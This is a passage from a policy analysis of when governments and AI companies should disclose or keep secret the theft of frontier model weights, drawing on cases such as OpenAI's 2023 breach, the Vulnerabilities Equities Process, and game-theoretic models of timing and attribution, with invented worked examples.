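A government that wants to hide a loss for other reasons, such as an approaching election, can use counterintelligence as an excuse and answer any request for proof by saying that the proof is secret. Belmont's memo on the Venona cables contains both a genuine reason for secrecy and a convenient one, so the motives can be hard to separate even for someone who has read the documents.

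Companies also keep thefts quiet without claiming a counterintelligence reason. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so this was not a weight theft.

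OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the Times, they saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a national security threat.

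OpenAI's handling of the breach does not fit a counterintelligence motive. Anyone trying to keep a spy unaware would have told the FBI early and the whole staff late, if at all. OpenAI did the reverse. It also relied on its own judgement that the hacker had no foreign ties, which a counterintelligence service would have been better placed to assess. One employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Outsiders could not press the point because they did not know about the breach.

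In autumn 2026, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on attempts to access their weights and what security measures they used, Alper reported. Khanna wrote that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment.

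Khanna's request covers attempted thefts as well as successful ones, so a company that answered fully would have to mention failed attempts that no law requires it to report. But companies don't have to answer a letter from one legislator, and a company could hardly describe in a public reply a theft that the FBI wants kept quiet. It could answer in a closed session, where a refusal would more strongly suggest that it had something to hide. Companies also couldn't report a theft that only an intelligence agency had discovered.

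Someone who learns of a secret, during or after the event, can look for signs of why it was kept. The signs below are inferences from the cases.

| Sign that the motive is counterintelligence | Where it was present | Where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The people keeping the secret name a date or an event that will end it | AT&T's delays, which needed fresh approval | Venona, with no end date |
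| Someone outside can review the secret and end it | The Afghan leak, through the courts | OpenAI, 2023 |
| Victims get help or a warning in secret | Hive | The Afghan leak, for most applicants |
| A security service knows early, and few others do | AT&T, which worked with the FBI | OpenAI, 2023 |
| The silence ends once the thief knows he has been found | FireEye, which published the SolarWinds backdoor within a day of telling the company | OPM's vague statement of July 2014 |

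No single sign shows whether a stated need for secrecy is real. The secrecy around Venona had no end date, yet the need to protect the source was real. The ministry did not warn most of the Afghan applicants, but the Taliban would probably have heard if it had written to 19,000 people, so its failure to warn them is poor evidence that its stated fear was false. Outside review is limited by what the reviewer sees, and judges in such cases depend largely on the government's own assessment of the danger.

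For stolen weights the third sign is the most useful, because there are so few companies to warn. Suppose a government with a genuine reason for secrecy would quietly warn the other frontier developers 80% of the time, and one hiding a failure would do so 30% of the time. An observer who started at even odds and learned that the government had warned none of them would put the chance of a genuine reason at about 22%. These percentages are guesses, and the government might have stayed silent because it suspected an insider at one of those developers. But it could tell a cleared committee about that suspicion, and the committee could check it.

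## Deciding how long to stay silent

A government with a genuine reason to hide a weight theft still has to decide when to stop hiding it. American agencies already have procedures for similar decisions, such as whether to attack a target they are also spying on, or whether to tell a software maker about a flaw they could exploit. No agency designed these procedures for stolen weights, but they show which interests agencies usually consider and which they can easily overlook.

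### How agencies weigh secrets now

American military planners make a gain/loss assessment before a cyber operation that might lose them intelligence. Suppose a unit wants to disable a server that an enemy uses to send orders, and an intelligence service has been reading those orders. The planners compare the benefit of disabling the server with the intelligence the service would lose, and consider whether they could reach the same goal another way. Allies or other agencies may also be using the server as a source, possibly without the planners' knowledge. Because the assessment compares a military gain with an intelligence loss, it has no obvious place for harm to outsiders, such as an unwarned hospital or rival developer.

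The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) gives more weight to outsiders. It covers software flaws that the government has found and the maker does not know about. An agency could use such a flaw to spy, or report it so that the maker can fix it. "Equities" means the interests that different agencies have in the decision. The Obama administration set up the process, and the White House released a charter for it in November 2017.

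Under the United States Government (2017) charter, an agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat, which tells the other agencies. Those with an interest try to agree on what to do, and if they cannot, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies decides. The board presumes that it should disclose the flaw "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. If it withholds the flaw, it must reconsider every year. It can also choose something in between, such as telling allied governments in secret or publishing a way to limit the damage without describing the flaw.

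The charter groups the board's questions under four kinds of interest. The last column of the table is an inference about how those questions would change after a weight theft.

| Interest | Question about a flaw | Question about stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product, and would they install a fix? | Who could protect themselves if they knew, and would they? |
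| Intelligence, police and military operations | How useful is the flaw, and would disclosure reveal a source? | What does the thief's ignorance bring in, and would disclosure reveal a source? |
| Commerce | What would industry think if it learned that the government had known? | Would AI developers still report thefts to the government? |
| Foreign partners | How would other governments react? | Would allies who were not warned share less? |

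Critics of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process have mostly complained about its secrecy. Open Technology Institute's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) called the process "highly secretive" even while welcoming the charter's release. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* traced the release to criticism after allegations that major attacks had exploited flaws the government was withholding. The NSA runs the secretariat, although it also gains from keeping flaws secret. It reported the flaw behind EternalBlue to Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool. The charter also allows agreements with partners that restrict what the government may disclose, so a promise to whoever supplied a flaw can keep it secret.

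No comparable process for stolen weights appears to be public. The closest is the Attorney General's power to delay a listed company's notice to investors, but that covers only what the company says, so it does not apply when only the government knows of the theft. A government could adapt the VEP, though a yearly review would be far too slow for a model that may be out of date within months. The presumption in favour of disclosure would also need a different justification, because disclosing a weight theft only helps people prepare for the danger and does not let the maker remove it, as reporting a flaw does.

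### A weekly rule

A simple way to make the decision is to repeat it every week. The government stays silent for another week only if

g + s > c + hK

Here g is what the government gains that week because the thief has had no warning. He has not rushed his copying or destroyed evidence, and he may still believe false material. The value of that week's intelligence from a source that disclosure would expose, such as an agent in his laboratory, is s. On the other side, c is the week's harm to people who do not know about the theft, such as other developers the same group is attacking. The chance that the secret gets out that week is h, and K is the extra loss if it does, for example because an ally learns from a newspaper that Washington had not told it about the theft.

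In this invented example, g starts at 10 and halves every two weeks as defenders finish mapping the intrusion. The source yields 2 a week. The harm c starts at 3 and rises by 1 a week. Since h is 5% and K is 40, hK is always 2.

| Week | g | g + s | c | c + hK | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 5 | +7 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 4 | 6 | +3.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 8 | −2.5 |
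| 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 9 | −4.5 |

The government should disclose the theft at week 2, because after that silence does more harm than good. The first two weeks of silence bring a total net benefit of about 10, but a government that waits until week 6 then loses about 13, which leaves it worse off than if it had announced the theft immediately.

The answer depends heavily on c, the harm to others. If c is three times as large, silence is barely worthwhile in week 0 (12 against 11), and disclosure is due at week 1. If c is zero, as it is for an agency that counts only its own gains and losses, silence never ends, because the source's yield always offsets the risk of a leak and g never quite reaches zero. This result is fragile because s and hK are exactly equal. If h were 6% instead of 5%, disclosure would be due at week 10.

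Telling a few parties reduces the week's harm, c, but increases the weekly chance of a leak, h. Suppose that 50 people know the secret and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given week, for a combined chance of about 5%. If the government tells 50 more people at other AI companies, the combined chance rises to about 9.5%, which adds roughly 1.8 to hK. The warning is worthwhile if it reduces c by more than that. At week 2, when c is 5, it would have to prevent a little over a third of the harm. In practice, some people would probably be much more likely to leak than others, so choosing whom to tell may matter more than how many.

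A secret that has a 5% chance of getting out each week has only a 7% chance of lasting a year. For a secret to have an even chance of lasting twenty years, the weekly chance of a leak must be about 0.07%. A government that plans to protect an agent for decades must therefore let very few people know about him. It cannot do that if the secret also includes a break-in that hundreds of the victim's employees helped to clean up.

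### Each reason has its own clock

The three counterintelligence reasons for silence last for different lengths of time. The danger of tipping off the thief mostly ends once he is evicted from the compromised systems, but a source may need protection for life. A deception usually falls in between, because it can continue until the material the thief holds is out of date.

A government that makes a single decision about the whole theft will tend to keep every fact secret for as long as the most sensitive one requires. It would do better to ask each week, for each fact separately, whether to keep hiding it. After evicting the intruders, it can usually announce that someone broke in and copied a model. It may withhold the culprit's name for longer, and say nothing for decades about an agent who saw the stolen file arrive. This works only if something other than the agent, such as the company's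 logs, can explain how the theft was discovered. Otherwise, announcing the theft could expose him, and the government has to keep all of it secret for as long as his safety requires.

How long a deception can last and how long a warning stays useful both depend on how fast a stolen model loses its edge. A rough measure is how long openly published models take to match the best closed ones, since anyone can then download a model as capable as the stolen one. The House Homeland Security Committee's account of Zhipu's model suggests a lag of about five months for building cyberattacks, but this rests on a single comparison in one field by one unnamed developer. A stolen model that the public has never used might keep its edge for longer, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. The thief may also improve the copy with further training, and so stay ahead even after open models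 match the original.

If five months is about right, the harm from silence should grow while the thief has something that defenders are not prepared for, then shrink as they prepare for open models of similar strength, rather than rise forever as it does in the invented example. A government that applied the weekly rule only in the sixth month might find that silence was doing little harm again, but only because the people it could have warned had already gone through the dangerous period without help. The same lag limits the gain from secrecy. A model stolen at the start of an intrusion as long as the SolarWinds one would probably have become ordinary before anyone noticed the theft.

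### When to use a secret advantage

The weekly rule can give the wrong disclosure date when a big opportunity lies ahead, because it compares only one week with the next. Suppose each week of silence does 2 units more harm than good, but in five weeks the police can seize the only server holding the stolen file, a benefit of 30 units. Under the rule, the government would disclose at once, although waiting would leave it 20 units better off. The rule gives the right date only if the net benefit of another week of silence, once it turns negative, stays negative.

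The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a general form of this problem in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). Cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons can surprise an opponent, but using one usually risks revealing it, so its owner must choose between using it now and saving it for something more important. In Axelrod's model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes reach a threshold and then act.

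He illustrated the idea with a die. A player who accepts any throw wins $7 on average, while one who waits for a three or better wins $8.25. Waiting for a five or better lowers the average to $6, and waiting for a six loses $3 on average. These figures fit a game in which an accepted throw pays twice its number in dollars and each rejected throw costs its number. Waiting raises the player's winnings up to a point, after which the added cost of rejected throws exceeds the increase in the prize.

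Waiting might allow great harm, as a notorious wartime claim illustrates. Some writers have said that Britain let German bombers hit Coventry in 1940 to avoid revealing that it could read German messages. Axelrod's notes cite one historian who accepted the story and two, Michael Howard and David Kahn, who disputed it.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to hacking tools. They call the chance that a tool still works next year after its owner uses it "stealth", and the chance that it still works if he does not use it "persistence". The value of the tool is

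V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

where q is the chance that the stakes in a given year reach the threshold, G the average gain when they do, P the persistence, S the stealth and w a discount for later gains, which they set at 0.9. The owner picks the threshold that makes V largest. If the stakes each year are like the throw of a die, persistence is 0.8 and stealth 0.4, he should wait for a three, which makes the tool worth 5.77, compared with 5.47 if he used it at every opportunity. Waiting is more attractive when stealth is low, persistence is high and the largest stakes are rare.

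A government can apply the formula to its secret knowledge of a theft. A public accusation ends the secret, so its stealth is zero. If the secret has a 90% chance of surviving another year unused, the government should wait to accuse until the stakes reach a four on the die. If the chance is only 50%, it should accuse once they reach a two, because the secret will probably come out anyway. If the stakes instead double with each face of the die, from 1 to 32, a government with the 90% chance should wait for a five. A quiet warning to another developer has fairly high stealth, since the thief may never hear of it, so under the model the government should use such warnings early and often.

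It helps to separate accusing the thief from warning possible victims. An accusation may be worth more in a later crisis, when allies are deciding whether to join in sanctions, but a warning loses value with every week the thief has to act. Axelrod's model does not capture this well because it assumes that the stakes do not depend on whether the owner uses the advantage. After a weight theft they do, since people who have not been warned are easier to attack. The only penalties for waiting in the 2014 version are the discount and the risk of losing the tool, so it leaves out the continuing harm, written as c in the weekly rule.

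Axelrod also noted that important events are few in peacetime, while a broken code or a spy can be lost in any year. A country that expects a long peace therefore has reason to use such an advantage sooner, for instance to influence what the other side invests in. The deception that followed the Farewell documents fits this reasoning, since the Americans used what they knew to waste Soviet effort instead of saving that knowledge for a war.

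Silence can become more valuable over time as the thief's suspicions fade. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models a spy who may or may not be able to observe an opponent. The opponent would like to act on what he knows, but can also mislead the spy at some loss to himself. If the spy acts on secret knowledge, the opponent realises that he is being watched. If the spy does nothing unusual for a period, the opponent becomes less suspicious and behaves more openly, which makes it more tempting to exploit him. The spy therefore feigns ignorance at first and strikes later, at a time the opponent cannot predict.

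For example, a thief might think there is a 50% chance that someone is watching him and a 20% chance that a watcher would react in any given week. After one quiet week he should lower his estimate that he is being watched to 44%, and after two to 39%. He may then contact his helper inside the company or use the stolen model less carefully. In that case g would rise for a while instead of halving every two weeks, and the simple rule would end the silence too early. But this depends on the thief believing a watcher would have reacted by now. A professional intelligence service knows that watchers wait, so it would learn less from a few quiet weeks.

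### When to name the culprit

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, modeled when a victim should tolerate an attack and when it should blame the attacker. In their model, an attacker is vulnerable to blame if exposure or retaliation would hurt him. A victim who knows that the attacker is vulnerable should always blame him. If the victim knows that the attacker is not vulnerable, it should blame him only if saying nothing would leave it worse off than accusing him in vain.

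A victim who is unsure should make the accusation if its estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is above

v* = (F − n) / (b + F)

where b is the benefit of blaming an attacker whom it hurts, F the cost of an accusation that fails, and n the cost of doing nothing. (These letters differ from those in the paper, to avoid a clash with the weekly rule.) With invented values of 6 for b and 4 for F, and no cost for inaction, the victim should be at least 40% sure. If inaction costs 3, the threshold falls to 10%.

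A government faces little pressure to act while nobody else knows about the theft, so secrecy makes further secrecy easier. If the secret leaks, that pressure jumps, and the government may accuse someone on evidence it had found insufficient the day before. Edwards and colleagues describe something similar in 2016, when public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work. They also suggest that a victim facing an invulnerable attacker might reduce its losses by reducing public outcry. Doing so would serve the government's own interests, but hiding the theft to reduce outcry would harm people whom their game-theoretic model leaves out.

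The paper does allow for intelligence losses from blaming an attacker, which can include revealing how well the victim can trace attacks, as American officials feared after the OPM breach. But its model has only one round and one audience. The victim either blames the attacker or stays silent, and it cannot warn other developers, announce a theft without naming anyone, or wait a month and decide again. The model's most surprising result is that a better ability to trace attacks seldom deters them. The attacker weighs how much he gains from the attack against how much blame would hurt him. A thief gains a great deal from a frontier AI model, so blame would have to hurt him badly to deter him.

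States may also ignore spying to preserve good relations. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson 2024) models two governments that spy on each other and gain from normal relations, such as trade. If one exposes the other's spies, it loses both the good relations and its own spying. Each side therefore tolerates espionage up to a tacit threshold, which is higher when the two states gain more from their relationship, and acts only when the other crosses it. A government might tolerate the theft of some research notes but not of its best model. This motive is diplomatic, and including it in g can make a trade negotiation look like a counterintelligence reason.

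### Who supplies the numbers

The hardest part of using any of these rules is estimating the quantities. An intelligence service can say roughly what a source has produced, so it can usually support its estimates of g and s with examples. Nobody can measure the harm to a developer that does not know it is a target, so c will be a guess, and the people best placed to correct it have not been told. Gains to an intelligence service and harm to hospitals also have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other.

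A rule like this can still be useful. A government can write down its estimates in the first week, which makes it harder to raise the value of a source later to justify a decision already made. It can have an agency that gains nothing from the secret, such as the health or treasury department, estimate c. It can also repeat the calculation with c tripled. In the invented example, that moves disclosure forward by only one week, so a dispute over c would matter little if both dates were a few days away. If tripling c moved the date by six months, officials would know that their decision depended almost entirely on a guess.
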